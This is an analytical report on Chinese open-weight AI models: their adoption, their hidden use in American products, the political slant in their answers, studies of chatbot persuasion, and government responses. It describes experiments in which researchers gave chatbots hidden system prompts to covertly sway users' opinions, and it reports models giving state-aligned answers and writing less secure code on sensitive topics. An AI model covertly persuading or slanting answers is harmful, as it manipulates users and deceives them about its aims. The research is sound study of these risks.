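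In July 2026 Xi Jinping told the World AI Conference in Shanghai that "we must" encourage "open source and openness, cooperation and sharing". Webster warns against treating this as a firm commitment. The phrase "open source and openness" goes back to a 2017 government plan, written before the current kind of language model existed, and Xi next called for "security and controllability". Webster thinks the government has not decided how to balance openness with security and control.

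Chinese developers publish their models' weights largely out of self-interest. Alibaba sells cloud computing, and businesses that build on its Qwen models may become cloud customers. A product director at Z.ai wrote that sharing models creates "a much larger market for our premium enterprise services". Webster adds that American export controls leave Chinese companies short of chips, so they struggle to serve users while training their next models. If other companies run the published weights on their own machines, the developer needs fewer chips.

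DeepSeek seems to have succeeded with little or no direct state support, according to Meinhardt and colleagues. Premier Li Qiang invited its founder to a government meeting only after the company's V3 model had attracted wide attention. Baidu published the weights of its Ernie 4.5 models in June 2025 under pressure from rivals' open releases, although its chief executive had been one of China's loudest defenders of closed models. Both companies seem to have responded more to competition than to government direction. The two motives are hard to separate completely, though, because a Chinese company has good reason to do what its government praises.

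This openness may not last. Some new licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements with the developer, and the House committees cite reports that Beijing has considered restricting overseas access to China's most advanced models. Such restrictions would be odd if the government's main aim were to spread its political views through AI. Protecting a technological lead or preventing misuse would explain them better.

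Webster doubts that fear of dissidents will cause a clampdown, because people in China would still have to spread their message on closely monitored platforms. He thinks cyberattacks are a more likely trigger. In September 2026, a month after he wrote, an American developer reported that the newest open-weight model from Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) could build complete cyberattack tools on its own.

### Billions of downloads

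The most common measures of adoption count different things, and none of them counts people.

| Measure | Recent figure | What it counts | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Downloads | Over 3 billion for Alibaba's models in six months of 2026 | Each time a person or program fetches a file | How often anyone uses the copy, and how many people it serves |
| Derivative models | Over 170,000 built on Qwen by November 2026 | Modified versions on Hugging Face | Private versions, and whether anyone uses the public ones |
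| Marketplace traffic | 111 trillion tokens through six Chinese models in one week | Text going into and out of models on OpenRouter | Local copies, developers' own apps, and the number of people |

The download figure comes from Fortune (2026), which gives 418 million downloads for Google and 227 million for Meta in 2026 up to mid-August. Three billion downloads in six months is about 16 million a day. People can't be making that many new installations, so automated systems probably account for most of the downloads.

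Downloads are also heavily concentrated. By Hugging Face's summer count, 1.5 percent of models received 99.2 percent of all downloads, and 85.6 percent of models had never reached 200 downloads. Among models of known size, those with fewer than 1 billion weights made up 83 percent of all downloads to date. Those with more than 100 billion, which include the models that compete with Claude and GPT, made up 1 percent.

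Estimates of China's share of open-weight model downloads vary with the method used. Meinhardt and colleagues put it at 17.1 percent for the year to August 2025, compared with 15.8 percent for the United States. Hugging Face (2026) put it at 41 percent for the preceding year, a figure that also appears in the House report. A table published by The Decoder gives China 44.2 percent of 2025 downloads and the United States 27.9 percent, but it counts only downloads in a model's first year, which raises the share of countries with many new models.

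Hugging Face also reports that about half of all downloads are of models with no clear home country. The 41 percent is probably a share of a different total, since otherwise only about 9 percent would remain for the United States and all other countries. Counting only Chinese and American models partly avoids this problem. China's share of those downloads is 52 percent in the figures from Meinhardt and colleagues and 61 percent in The Decoder's table.

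Counts of derivative models differ too. Alibaba told Fortune in August that its models had more than 300,000 derivatives, while Constellation Research reported that Hugging Face had counted 151,448 built on Qwen. Roughly 200 new ones appeared on Hugging Face each day, which is consistent with its later count of over 170,000. Many derivatives are just compressed copies that run on cheaper machines, and most have probably had very few users.

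### Tokens and people

Traffic on OpenRouter is closer to actual use. In the week to 22 November 2026, it handled 210 trillion tokens, and six of its nine most used models were Chinese, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026). Those six handled 111 trillion tokens, so Chinese models had at least 53 percent of the traffic. The three American models in the top nine handled about 19 trillion, according to 陈's *Chinas Große Sprachmodelle bauen ihren Vorsprung bei der API-Nutzung aus* (2026), a report for the Chinese state portal China.org.cn. One of the three, Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra, is also open-weight.

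Most of this text never reaches a human reader. OpenRouter's *State of AI 2026* (2026) estimates that agents, programs that call a model repeatedly to finish a task, accounted for 79 percent of tokens in November but only 21 percent of requests. Agent requests are long because an agent sends its earlier instructions and results back to the model at every step. The average agent request in October contained 86,200 tokens, about 24 times as many as the roughly 3,500 in requests from accounts that behaved like people.

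Ranked by spending, closed models lead on OpenRouter, with nearly three-quarters of the money. Companies increasingly send simple tasks to cheap models and save expensive ones for difficult work, according to 龙 in *占比达41%！中国开源模型下载量超越美国*. The article also reports that open models handled nearly a third of AI requests on another platform, Vercel, in June 2026. On OpenRouter, open models had 78 percent of tokens by late November. The two figures use different units and months, but the gap is a reason not to treat OpenRouter's customers as typical.

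The regional evidence is mostly about developers and sellers. The think tank Rockbridge Network Korea found that 49.3 percent of the 1,845 models South Korean accounts published on Hugging Face between January and August 2026 were built on Chinese models, up from 1.2 percent in 2023. China's state-run *Global Times* reported the count in *Chinese AI models underpin nearly half of S.Korean developers' new releases* (Ma, 2026). Singapore's SEA-LION adapts Qwen to Southeast Asian languages, and Huawei has marketed DeepSeek as part of its cloud services in South Africa and elsewhere in sub-Saharan Africa. Chinese models are therefore available in both regions, but these examples don't show how many people there use Chinese chatbots.

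### Hidden inside American products

The House committees examined how three American companies use the models. Airbnb runs customised versions of Qwen on servers in the United States. One powers an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls a day, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026).

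The food delivery company DoorDash had approved and deployed 25 families of Chinese models. It counted any family with at least $5,000 in computing and operating costs, a low threshold for a company its size, so some of these uses may be minor. Replacing one model inside a larger system could take up to six months, but DoorDash said it could drop most of the others almost immediately. This weakens the committees' comparison with Huawei equipment, which took years to remove.

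The third company, Anysphere, built Composer 2, the main model in its programming tool Cursor, on a model from Moonshot AI. The public learned this only when an independent developer identified the original model. One company can download a model, adapt and rename it, then sell it inside a product to a second company that never learns where the model came from.

A government that looked for Chinese AI in sales records would also have missed Airbnb and DoorDash, which had no contract with any Chinese developer and had paid none of them. Bot Mutiny reports that the committees called the three companies "illustrative, not exhaustive", so the findings don't show how common such use is, only that it can be large and invisible to customers.

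### How many people encounter the politics?

Carl Franzen, an editor at the technology site VentureBeat, told ChinaFile that businesses' customers are more likely to ask "Where is my order?" than to ask about Taiwan or Tiananmen. If one in 10,000 exchanges with Airbnb's assistant touched on a subject Beijing considers sensitive, there would be eight such exchanges a day.

There seems to be no published count of how often people ask Chinese models about politics or the news, so any estimate of exposure has to assume what share of use concerns those topics. The table starts with the 3 billion downloads and shows how quickly that number shrinks. Only the 3 billion and the 17 percent come from data. The other figures are invented for illustration.

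| Step | Share or multiplier | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Downloads in six months | | 3 billion |
| Models with at least 1 billion weights | 17% | 510 million |
| Separate installations, without automated and repeat downloads | 1% | 5.1 million |
| Installations still in regular use after testing | 10% | 510,000 |
| People who use them | 100 per installation | 51 million |
| People whose product takes open-ended questions | 20% | 10.2 million |
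| People who ask about a subject the slant affects in a given month | 2% | 204,000 |
| People who get a slanted answer | 25% | 51,000 |

The 17 percent is what remains after removing models with fewer than 1 billion weights, many of which do jobs such as sorting or searching text. It covers all of Hugging Face, so Qwen's share may differ. The last step allows for users who write in English and for derivative models that have lost the slant.

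Six of the steps in this estimate are guesses. Doubling all six would raise the result to about 3.3 million people a month, and halving them would lower it to about 800. Even the higher figure is about a tenth of 1 percent of the download count. The BBC World Service has 355 million weekly users. Not all of them come for political news, but they see it far more often than users of a booking assistant do.

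The calculation leaves out people who use a developer's own app, and a popular app could expose more people to slanted answers than a much larger number of downloads. Suppose a Chinese chatbot app has 50 million users abroad, 2 percent of them ask about an affected subject each month, and half of those get a slanted answer. That gives 500,000 people, almost ten times the result in the table, because everyone who opens a chatbot app can ask it anything. Governments can also see and block an app more easily than any other means of access.

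### When nobody asks about politics

Some people could encounter the Chinese government's wording without raising a political subject. Suppose a travel website uses a Chinese model to translate its hotel descriptions, including 2,000 for hotels in Taiwan. If the model writes "Taiwan, China" in 5 percent of those 2,000, or 100 descriptions, and 1,000 people read each of the 100, then 100,000 people see Beijing's preferred name. That is about twice the audience in the table. This resembles broadcasting, since one piece of text reaches many people who didn't ask the model for it.

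The percentages in this example are also invented. Ozerov's audit found official terms for Taiwan in some routine work, but no published test seems to have measured how often they appear in translations.

Yaqiu Wang, a free-expression researcher at the University of Chicago, argues in ChinaFile that political censorship affects what a model learns in general, so that false information spreads to subjects unrelated to politics. CEIAS's results give this little support, since the Chinese models it tested handled everyday questions about other countries normally.

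Programming is a possible exception. Bot Mutiny reports that the House committees cite research in which some Chinese models wrote less secure code when the request mentioned a politically sensitive subject. A programmer building a membership site for a Tibetan charity isn't asking a political question, but the site could end up easier to break into.

Place names are easier to fix. A travel company could check every translation against a list of approved names, if someone there knew about the problem. Readers are unlikely to point it out, because they would assume the hotel or the website chose the wording.

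## Can a slanted model change its users' minds?

A chatbot can shift people's political opinions considerably when researchers pay people to talk to it and tell it to argue. In an eight-week experiment in which people mostly chose their own topics, the shift was about a tenth as large. Nobody seems to have tested whether a Chinese model's ordinary answers about China change what its users think.

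### Conversations designed to persuade

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults each discuss one of 707 political issues with one of 19 language models. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, talked to a model instructed to change their mind, and rated the statement again. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. Participants ended up 9.4 points closer to the model's side than people who had no such conversation. When the researchers contacted some of them a month later, about 40 percent of the effect remained.

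The models persuaded people mostly by offering facts. Models told to offer facts and evidence shifted people's opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as possible, and each extra checkable claim was associated with a gain of about 0.3 points. Graders rated 81 percent of the claims as accurate, and telling one model to invent information did not make it more persuasive. Many state-aligned answers also consist of true facts that favour one side, so accuracy alone doesn't make them harmless.

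Nine of the models were versions of Alibaba's Qwen1.5, but the researchers told them to argue about British issues, so the results don't measure any slant of their own. Hackenburg and colleagues also made a small open-weight model, Llama 3.1 8B, more persuasive. They had it write at least 12 replies at each turn and used a second model to pick the most promising, which raised its effect from about 6 points to 9. A government could do the same with a Chinese model. The audits have found models that give official answers, but none that developers trained to win arguments.

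People's views of candidates are harder to change than their views of policies, at least in the United States. AEI's *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion* describes an experiment in which a chatbot that favoured Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, about four times the average effect of political advertisements tested in 2016 and 2020. Similar chatbots moved Canadians and Poles by about 10 points. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, also found that chatbots were more persuasive than campaign advertisements. Of the seven models they compared, Claude models were generally the most persuasive and Grok the least.

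Even a neutral chatbot can change opinions. In *Biased AI can Influence Political Decision-Making* (2024), Democrats and Republicans moved towards the slant of the model they talked to, even when it opposed their party's usual position. But on topics that liberals tend to support, the neutral model also moved both parties in a liberal direction, and the liberal model moved them no further. Researchers therefore have to compare a slanted model with a neutral one to measure the effect of the slant. If they compared it with no conversation, they would attribute to the slant changes that any chatbot might cause.

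Not every change of mind is a sign of manipulation. *DeliberationBench* (2026) found that conversations with language models shifted opinions in much the same way as deliberative polls, in which citizens discuss an issue in depth.

### Suggestions while people write

People also use AI to help them write, and may absorb its opinions without discussing anything. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci et al., 2026) reports two experiments in which 2,582 participants wrote about public issues while an AI assistant suggested how to continue their sentences. The researchers had set the assistant to favour one side. According to The Star's *AI can sway your opinion, even when you know it's biased*, it leaned left on the death penalty and genetically modified organisms, and right on fracking and voting rights for felons.

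Participants' opinions moved towards the assistant's side on all these issues. Particle.news' *Biased AI Autocomplete Can Shift Opinions, Peer-Reviewed Study Finds* reports a shift of about half a point on a scale from 1 to 5. Even people who didn't accept the suggestions changed their opinions, and most participants didn't notice the bias. The suggestions had more effect than similar arguments shown as ordinary text.

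The result matters for open-weight models because a company can build a writing tool on one without telling its customers. A student who starts a sentence about Taiwan could be offered the Chinese government's wording, and might come to treat it as their own. But the Cornell team deliberately set the assistant to push one position, and nobody appears to have measured how often an unmodified Chinese model would do this. The survey also came right after the writing task, so it doesn't show whether the change lasted.

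### Eight weeks of covert argument

In all these experiments, the researchers chose the topic. For *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) instead built a chatbot service for people to use as they liked. Like ChatGPT, it offered web search, file uploads and voice conversations. Its default model was DeepSeek V3.2, and users could switch to Claude Sonnet 5.

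They recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota and gave them four weeks to get used to the service. They then randomly divided 3,160 of them into three groups for eight weeks:

- **Covert persuasion (1,422 people).** A hidden system prompt told the chatbot to argue against the user's existing view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone. It was to add one or two sentences on the subject when a conversation touched on matters such as jobs or taxes, and at most once per conversation.
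- **No persuasion (1,106 people).** The chatbot had no such instruction.
- **One open conversation (632 people).** These users had the ordinary chatbot for eight weeks. In the final survey, they then had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

The covert arguments moved opinions by 0.034 SD, or 0.05 points on a five-point scale. The single open conversation moved them by 0.36 SD, or 0.49 points. In a ballot on a monthly payment of $1,500, the open conversation would have shifted the vote by about 21 percentage points and the covert arguments by about one. The covert effect is uncertain, since its 95 percent confidence interval runs from zero to 0.069 SD and none of the weekly surveys during the eight weeks detected an effect.

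Many users never encountered the message. After five weeks, only a third of the covert group had had a conversation in which basic income came up. The researchers then added an economics story to everyone's daily news digest and suggested economic topics on the home page, and exposure reached 60 percent by the end. Velez and colleagues had chosen basic income because it was easy to bring up. Only 0.7 percent of conversations on the service concerned the war in Iran, so an instruction to slant answers about a foreign dispute would have affected far fewer conversations.

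If the covert instruction affected only the people who met the topic, we can estimate its effect on them by dividing the average effect by the share exposed, which gives 0.034/0.60, or about 0.057 SD. Velez and colleagues use a stricter definition, counting people as exposed only if the chatbot argued its assigned side in at least one of their conversations. The instruction raised the share of users who met this definition by 51 percentage points, which gives 0.068 SD per exposed person.

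Both estimates are less than a fifth of the effect of the open conversation, so lack of exposure explains only part of the difference. The covert message was also much shorter, with a median of 54 words per conversation in sentences that named basic income, compared with 212 in the open one. Some of the effect may have faded before the final survey as well. Among users who had an opening for the topic in the last 24 hours, the estimate per exposed person was 0.14 SD, but the researchers picked out that group afterwards and warn against treating the result as causal.

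Repetition didn't seem to make the model more persuasive. The researchers used each person's earlier conversations to predict how often the topic would come up. The third of users with the highest predictions had more than twice as many persuasive conversations as the third with the lowest, but their opinions moved no further.

The covert group was slightly more likely than the group with no persuasion to call the chatbot biased, and slightly less willing to keep using it or recommend it to a friend. A company that wanted a larger effect could have its chatbot bring up the subject more often or argue harder, but more users would then notice the bias.

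A determined company could still do more than these researchers did, by training a model to persuade instead of only instructing it to. It also wouldn't warn users beforehand that they might see persuasive content, which the study had to do. But persuasion was also easier in the study than it would normally be, because participants earned $4 for each week in which they had at least ten conversations, and few Americans have firm views on basic income.

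Before the main experiment, Velez and colleagues ran a smaller test that may be closer to the case of a slanted answer. They paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot, which they had instructed either to present social media positively or to give a balanced account. Those who got the positive version were 0.168 SD more favourable to social media afterwards, and three weeks later the difference was still 0.101 SD.

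### What this means for a whole population

We can estimate a slanted model's effect on average opinion by multiplying three numbers:

average shift = share of adults who use the model × share of users exposed × effect per exposed person

If one adult in ten uses such a model and it works like the covert chatbot, the population's average opinion moves by 0.10 × 0.60 × 0.057, or about 0.0034 SD. The table compares this with three other cases. Its last column shows how many people would switch sides, assuming that the public starts out evenly divided and that opinions follow a bell curve.

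| Case, with one adult in ten using the model | Users exposed | Effect per exposed person | Average shift | Adults in 10,000 who change sides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covert remarks, as in the eight-week experiment | 60% | 0.057 SD | 0.0034 SD | 14 |
| One user in 20 asks about the subject and gets a one-sided answer | 5% | 0.168 SD | 0.0008 SD | 3 |
| Every user asks and gets a one-sided answer | 100% | 0.168 SD | 0.017 SD | 67 |
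| Every user has one openly persuasive conversation | 100% | 0.36 SD | 0.036 SD | 144 |

The second row is probably the most realistic for a Chinese model used abroad, though the 5 percent is a guess. A shift of three people in 10,000 would be too small for any opinion poll to detect. The shift in the last row would be enough to decide a close referendum, but it requires every user to sit through an argument.

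The effects could be much larger in particular communities than these averages suggest. Audits find more official answers in Chinese than in English, so a Chinese-speaking community abroad could be much more exposed than its neighbours. If everyone in such a community used the model, the figures in the last two columns would be ten times higher for its members. The calculation also leaves out anyone who hears the model's answer second-hand, from a friend or in an article written with its help.

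### Does it help to know where a model comes from?

A user who knows that a chatbot is Chinese might discount what it says about politics. *The persuasive power of large language models* (Liu, Hinrichs and Kunst, 2026) tested this with 403 Americans. Half of the conversations were with "DiscoveryAI", supposedly from an American company, and the rest were with "ZhengheAI", supposedly from a Chinese one. Both were actually OpenAI's GPT-4o, and both argued against the participant's view on government surveillance or on whether social media makes people stupid.

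Participants moved about ten points towards the chatbot's side on a 100-point scale, and labelling it "Chinese" or "American" made no detectable difference. The researchers excluded anyone who couldn't recall the chatbot's name and country afterwards, so the remaining participants had noticed the label. Before the conversation, people thought the "Chinese" chatbot less honest and well-meaning than the "American" one, though equally competent. But they argued with both in much the same way, and only 10 of their 1,209 messages insulted the chatbot or its origin.

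The study was too small to rule out a modest effect of the Chinese label. It could reliably detect only differences of at least 0.28 SD, nearly half of participants' average shift of 0.59 SD. So the label probably didn't halve the chatbot's influence, but the study could have missed a reduction of a quarter. The topics also gave a Chinese company no obvious reason to take a side. Liu, Hinrichs and Kunst acknowledge that the label might matter more in a conversation about Taiwan or trade.

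Warnings about what a chatbot might do have had clearer effects. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) showed some participants a short text before a persuasive conversation. The text explained that language models can be "prompted" to persuade or manipulate, and may present information selectively. Across two experiments with 3,208 Americans, the warning reduced the change in opinion by 48 percent. Telling people which side the chatbot would take did not clearly add to the effect. The warnings did not significantly reduce people's general trust in AI.

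A warning can also weaken a chatbot's influence by telling users that it is biased against their side. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had ChatGPT correct 2,144 Americans' misconceptions about economics, such as the belief that tax cuts pay for themselves. Some participants first read that the model was biased against their own party. The strongest version of this message reduced the correction's effect by 28 percent, and people who saw it wrote more and argued back more. ChatGPT was giving the consensus view among economists, so the warning made people less receptive to accurate information.

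The origin-label experiment could not have reliably detected a 28 percent cut, which would have been about 0.17 SD, so the results on labels and party bias may conflict less than they seem to. A "made in China" label also gives users much less information than a warning does, with no hint that the chatbot might try to persuade them or leave things out.

Warnings didn't help with the writing assistant. The Star quotes Mor Naaman, one of the Cornell researchers, as saying that they warned people before and after the task "and nothing helped". This may be because a person in a debate can argue back, while someone writing an essay is busy finding words and has no opponent to answer.

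### From arguments to ordinary answers

These experiments are an imperfect guide to Chinese models, which mostly give official answers when asked and don't try to persuade users. A user who asks about Xinjiang gets a whole reply on the subject, which is longer than the covert remarks about basic income. But the model usually doesn't know the user's opinion or keep arguing against it. In the British experiments, reading a single 200-word persuasive message moved people by about 7 points, compared with about 10 for a conversation. An official answer might move people by less than 7 points, since it isn't worded to persuade the person reading it.

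The social media test is probably the best available comparison, because the chatbot gave a one-sided account of a subject that people were already discussing. It suggests an effect of around 0.17 SD for a user who discusses an affected subject, before any of it fades. That is still a guess, because most people have their own experience of social media but know about Xinjiang only from what others tell them.

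People may be easier to influence on subjects they know little about. In *AI-Supported Information Seeking* (2026), slanted AI search results strongly affected opinions on ranked-choice voting, a system in which voters list candidates in order of preference. The effect was weaker among people who already knew of the system. The experiment with Chinese state videos in 19 countries showed that many foreigners know little about Chinese politics, so a single answer might be most of what they ever read about it. But Velez and colleagues expect that mostly people who follow politics closely will raise it with a chatbot, and their opinions are the hardest to change.

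Beliefs about facts may also change more easily than opinions about policy. In DiGiuseppe and Robison's control group, which saw no warning, 34 percent of participants who had strongly believed a misconception gave it up after three exchanges with ChatGPT. A model that states an official claim about Chinese history as fact might be similarly persuasive, and an experiment that asked only about people's general opinion of China could miss the change.

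### Tests with Chinese models

Chinese models can persuade people when told to. In a trial with 1,000 participants before the eight-week experiment, Velez and colleagues had DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5 argue about basic income. DeepSeek moved opinions by 0.56 standard deviations and Claude by 0.82, but neither was giving its own developer's or government's position.

*The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) comes closer to testing a model's natural slant. It measured which way various models leaned on each topic, then had people talk to them, in some cases without instructing the models to take a side. On immigration, the models that leaned conservative were Z.ai's GLM 5 Turbo and Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Haiku. Because one is Chinese and the other American, and Beijing has no obvious line to promote on immigration, the experiment can't isolate the influence of a Chinese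 state narrative.

### Refusals and missing facts

Research on refusals has mostly measured whether users like them. *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025) found that people rated a chatbot much lower when it refused a request than when it complied, and that a flat refusal lowered ratings more than one with an explanation. A user annoyed by a refusal may look for the answer elsewhere, in which case the refusal would only delay their finding it. The refusal might even draw attention to the subject.

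A wrong answer gives the user less reason to keep looking than a refusal does. *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026) compares people's reactions to correct answers, invented answers and refusals. It cites an earlier study in which an AI persona made up answers to 52 percent of the unanswerable questions it received, and users accepted the wrong answer in more than half of those cases. Those errors had no political purpose, but a fluent answer that repeats a state's official position could also lead users to stop looking.

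Omissions are the hardest to study, because the user doesn't know what is missing. The British experiments allow a very rough estimate of their effect. If each fact moves opinion by 0.3 points, a user who never sees four facts critical of a government would end up about 1.2 points more favourable to it than someone who sees all four. But the 0.3 figure comes from models that were giving many arguments for one side, and a single striking fact, such as the number of children who died in the Sichuan schools, could move opinion far more than four dull ones.

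An experiment could measure directly whether a slanted model changes its users' minds. People could ask their own questions about China using an unmodified Chinese model, a version retrained to remove the slant, or a search engine, without being told which model they were using. A week later, researchers could test each group's knowledge and opinions. Comparing the first two groups would show the effect of the slant, including the effect of anything the original model left out. The search engine group would show what people would have learned without a chatbot.

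## What are governments doing about it, and do the tools used against broadcasters fit?

Governments have restricted Chinese AI models mostly to protect personal data and national security, and few of their measures deal with political slant. They had four tools against foreign broadcasters: blocking a station, making it disclose its backers, monitoring its output and paying for a competing service. Blocking works fairly well against an app but poorly against a model file that people have already copied. Monitoring and competing services suit open-weight models better, though both are harder than they were with radio.

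### Blocking

The Soviet Union began jamming Voice of America (VOA) in 1948 by transmitting noise on the same frequencies. It jammed VOA and the BBC on and off, and Radio Liberty from its first broadcasts in 1953 until November 1988. Parta's estimates suggest that jamming moved listeners between Western stations more than it reduced their total audience, since most of the people who turned to Radio Liberty when its jamming stopped came from other Western stations. The total audience might still have been larger without jamming.

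The European Union's suspension of RT and Sputnik, another Russian state outlet, is the closest recent equivalent. In March 2022, days after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the EU told satellite operators, cable companies and internet providers to stop carrying them. It gave openly political reasons, saying that the outlets spread propaganda in support of the invasion and threatened public order. The EU's General Court upheld the suspension that July. The television channels disappeared quickly because a few companies controlled access to them, but copies of the websites kept appearing at new addresses. RT probably lost few readers anyway, since its web reach in France and Germany had been modest.

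Governments that ban DeepSeek's app have usually objected to how it handles data, not to what it says. In January 2025 Italy's data protection authority ordered the company to stop processing Italians' data, and the app disappeared from Italian app stores. South Korea suspended new downloads in February and allowed them again in April, after DeepSeek changed how it handled personal data. DeepSeek could meet the Korean regulator's objections without changing the model's answers about Taiwan. Neither order affected people who had downloaded the weights, and a copy on a user's own machine doesn't need to send data to China.

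Other bans cover governments' own use. Taiwan and Australia barred DeepSeek from government systems in early 2025, citing security. The United States followed in December through its annual defence act. Kraus (2026), in *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling*, writes that these annual acts have carried most successful federal AI legislation since 2022. AI Law Wiki's *NDAA FY2026 AI Provisions* calls section 1532 of the December act the first American statute to ban specific foreign AI products. The act also stops intelligence agencies from using DeepSeek, according to Tech Policy Press' *The good bad and really weird AI provisions*.

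Section 1532 covers AI developed by DeepSeek, by the investment firm High Flyer and by entities associated with High Flyer, according to AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1532*. The definition depends on who developed the model rather than how people access it, so it presumably includes a local copy of R1. It is less clear whether it includes R1 1776, because an American company retrained that model.

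The rest of the US government has more freedom. *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026), a Reuters story carried by AsiaOne, reports that a federal website used an Alibaba model to help people search proposed regulations. The No Adversarial AI Act, a bipartisan bill, would bar all federal agencies from buying or using models from companies with ties to the Chinese Communist Party. MeriTalk reports that an agency would need approval from Congress and the White House budget office for an exception.

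No country seems to have banned the public from possessing a model's weights. In January 2025 Senator Josh Hawley introduced a bill to ban imports of AI technology developed in China, which could have covered downloads, but it did not become law. The ban would have been very hard to enforce against individuals. A model with 27 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up 54 gigabytes and fits on a cheap memory stick. The American government could order Hugging Face, an American company, to remove Chinese models, but Alibaba runs its own download site.

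Governments can control companies more easily than they can control copies of a model. Airbnb and DoorDash have lawyers and auditors, and would probably stop using Qwen if the law required it. A ban could therefore remove a model from large consumer products even if thousands of people kept copies of it. That would greatly reduce the number of people who might see a slanted answer, but it would also end uses in which politics never comes up.

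The American government has considered indirect pressure too. *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026), which relays reporting by Axios, describes a mix of purchasing limits and security warnings. It also says the Commerce Department examined putting several Chinese laboratories on its Entity List, which would "effectively block American access" to their technology without a licence. That effect is doubtful, because Z.ai is already on the list, as the House Homeland Security Committee notes, and Americans can still download its models. The list mainly restricts what Americans may supply to a company, so it does little to restrict files the company gives away.

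### Disclosure

The United States passed the Foreign Agents Registration Act in 1938, largely in response to Nazi propaganda. It requires people who do political or publicity work in the country for a foreign government or other foreign client to register with the Justice Department, report their finances and label their material. The company that produced RT's American channel registered in 2017, and CGTN's American branch followed in 2019. RT lost its accreditation to cover Congress because of its registration, but both channels stayed on the air.

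Social media companies later added their own labels. When Twitter removed its labels in 2023, engagement with Russian, Chinese and Iranian state outlets rose sharply, according to NewsGuard. But Twitter had also stopped limiting how often it recommended those accounts, which may explain most of the rise.

Foreign-agent registration would rarely apply to an open-weight model, because the law covers those who act for a foreign client or under its direction. Airbnb had no contract with Alibaba and paid it nothing, so it is hard to call Airbnb anyone's agent. Under current proposals, companies would therefore name the model instead of registering as agents.

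In November 2026 the Treasury and the White House science office were discussing a rule that would require American companies to say on their websites if they use Chinese models. According to AsiaOne, the aim was to discourage the use of Chinese AI without new restrictions that might anger industry or Beijing. It was unclear whether the idea had much support inside the administration. Airbnb responded that its AI "runs overwhelmingly on US-origin models" and that it uses its few Chinese models only through approved American providers.

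Readers would learn little about slant from a label like this. The news and information company Thomson Reuters also uses Qwen. It says it "substantially retrained" the model for accuracy and neutrality and runs it on its own systems. Under the rule, it might have to make the same disclosure as a company that used the model unchanged. A company that used an American model to write in Mandarin would not have to disclose anything, although American models also move towards Beijing's positions in that language.

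The EU's AI Act has a similar gap. Colville and colleagues read it as requiring companies to tell users that they are dealing with AI, but not which AI. They describe how DeepSeek's name could disappear. A developer outside the EU builds a model on DeepSeek's and publishes it under a new name, and a European company then downloads that model and offers it to the public. The European company counts as a "deployer", which has lighter duties than a "provider", and nobody has to mention DeepSeek.

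Colville and colleagues also argue that the law gives companies a reason to leave a model's slant in place, because a deployer that substantially retrains or renames a model can become a provider and take on heavier duties. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines weaken this objection for general-purpose models. Someone who modifies one generally becomes its provider only if the changes use more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Singapore's SEA-LION team added about one token for every 360 in Qwen's training, so they would have needed roughly 120 times as much extra training to reach that threshold. The incentive is more serious for systems in areas the Act calls high-risk, such as some public services.

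One proposal is to make companies prominently disclose any outside model they build on, which its proponents expect to cost developers nothing extra. CEPA also calls for rules on disclosing the underlying model. The cost may be low for a company that knows which model it is using, but a company at the end of a long chain might have to trace the model's origin. Suppose three companies handle a model in turn, and each has a 90 percent chance of passing on its origin correctly. The last customer would then get the correct origin only 73 percent of the time. A disclosure rule also can't recover the origin of a model that someone renamed two years ago and passed on without records.

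The experiments on labels and warnings suggest that naming a model's country of origin would probably help users less than telling them what the model tends to leave out. Country labels might help companies more than users, because a company that knows it has bought a Chinese model can check the output.

### Testing

The BBC set up a service to monitor foreign radio systematically in 1939, and an American service followed in 1941. Their staff transcribed and translated broadcasts so that officials and journalists could see what other governments were telling the world. This gave people a shared record to use when they argued about the broadcasts, though it didn't stop them from being aired.

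Some regulators also ruled on the content of broadcasts. In 2019 the British regulator, Ofcom, fined RT £200,000 over seven programmes that broke its impartiality rules, mostly about Syria and the poisoning of a former Russian spy in Salisbury. Ofcom could fine RT because it held a British licence, which the developer of a downloaded model doesn't need.

The American government has come closest to running a monitoring service for AI. The 2025 AI Action Plan told CAISI, the federal AI standards centre, to check Chinese models for Communist Party talking points. CAISI published results of these checks for DeepSeek and Kimi, but its 2026 assessment of GLM-5.2 left politics out, so this testing seems to depend on current priorities. In June 2026 the House Science Committee approved a bill to establish the centre in law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by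 House Science* (2026). That would make the centre harder to abolish but would not by itself guarantee regular tests for slant.

The Open-Source AI Leadership Act would go further by making the Commerce Department assess leading models from "foreign adversaries" and publish the results, according to its sponsor, Rep. Gabe Evans (2026). The assessments would cover accuracy, censorship, data security and weapons risks, and would compare the foreign models with American ones on cost and performance.

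Europe has had individual tests, such as the Estonian and Swedish-funded ones, but the EU seems to have no regular testing programme. Colville and colleagues suggest that the EU's diplomatic service could run a fund for research on the use of AI in foreign information manipulation.

The AI Act has no rule against political slant as such. It bans manipulative techniques that distort people's behaviour and are likely to cause significant harm, and it treats systems intended to influence voting as high-risk. Makers of the most powerful general-purpose models must also assess "systemic risks", which, according to the Act's introductory text, include effects on democratic processes. A one-sided answer to a user's question about Tibet would probably fall under none of these provisions. A regulator might have a stronger case against a company that trained a model to manipulate voters.

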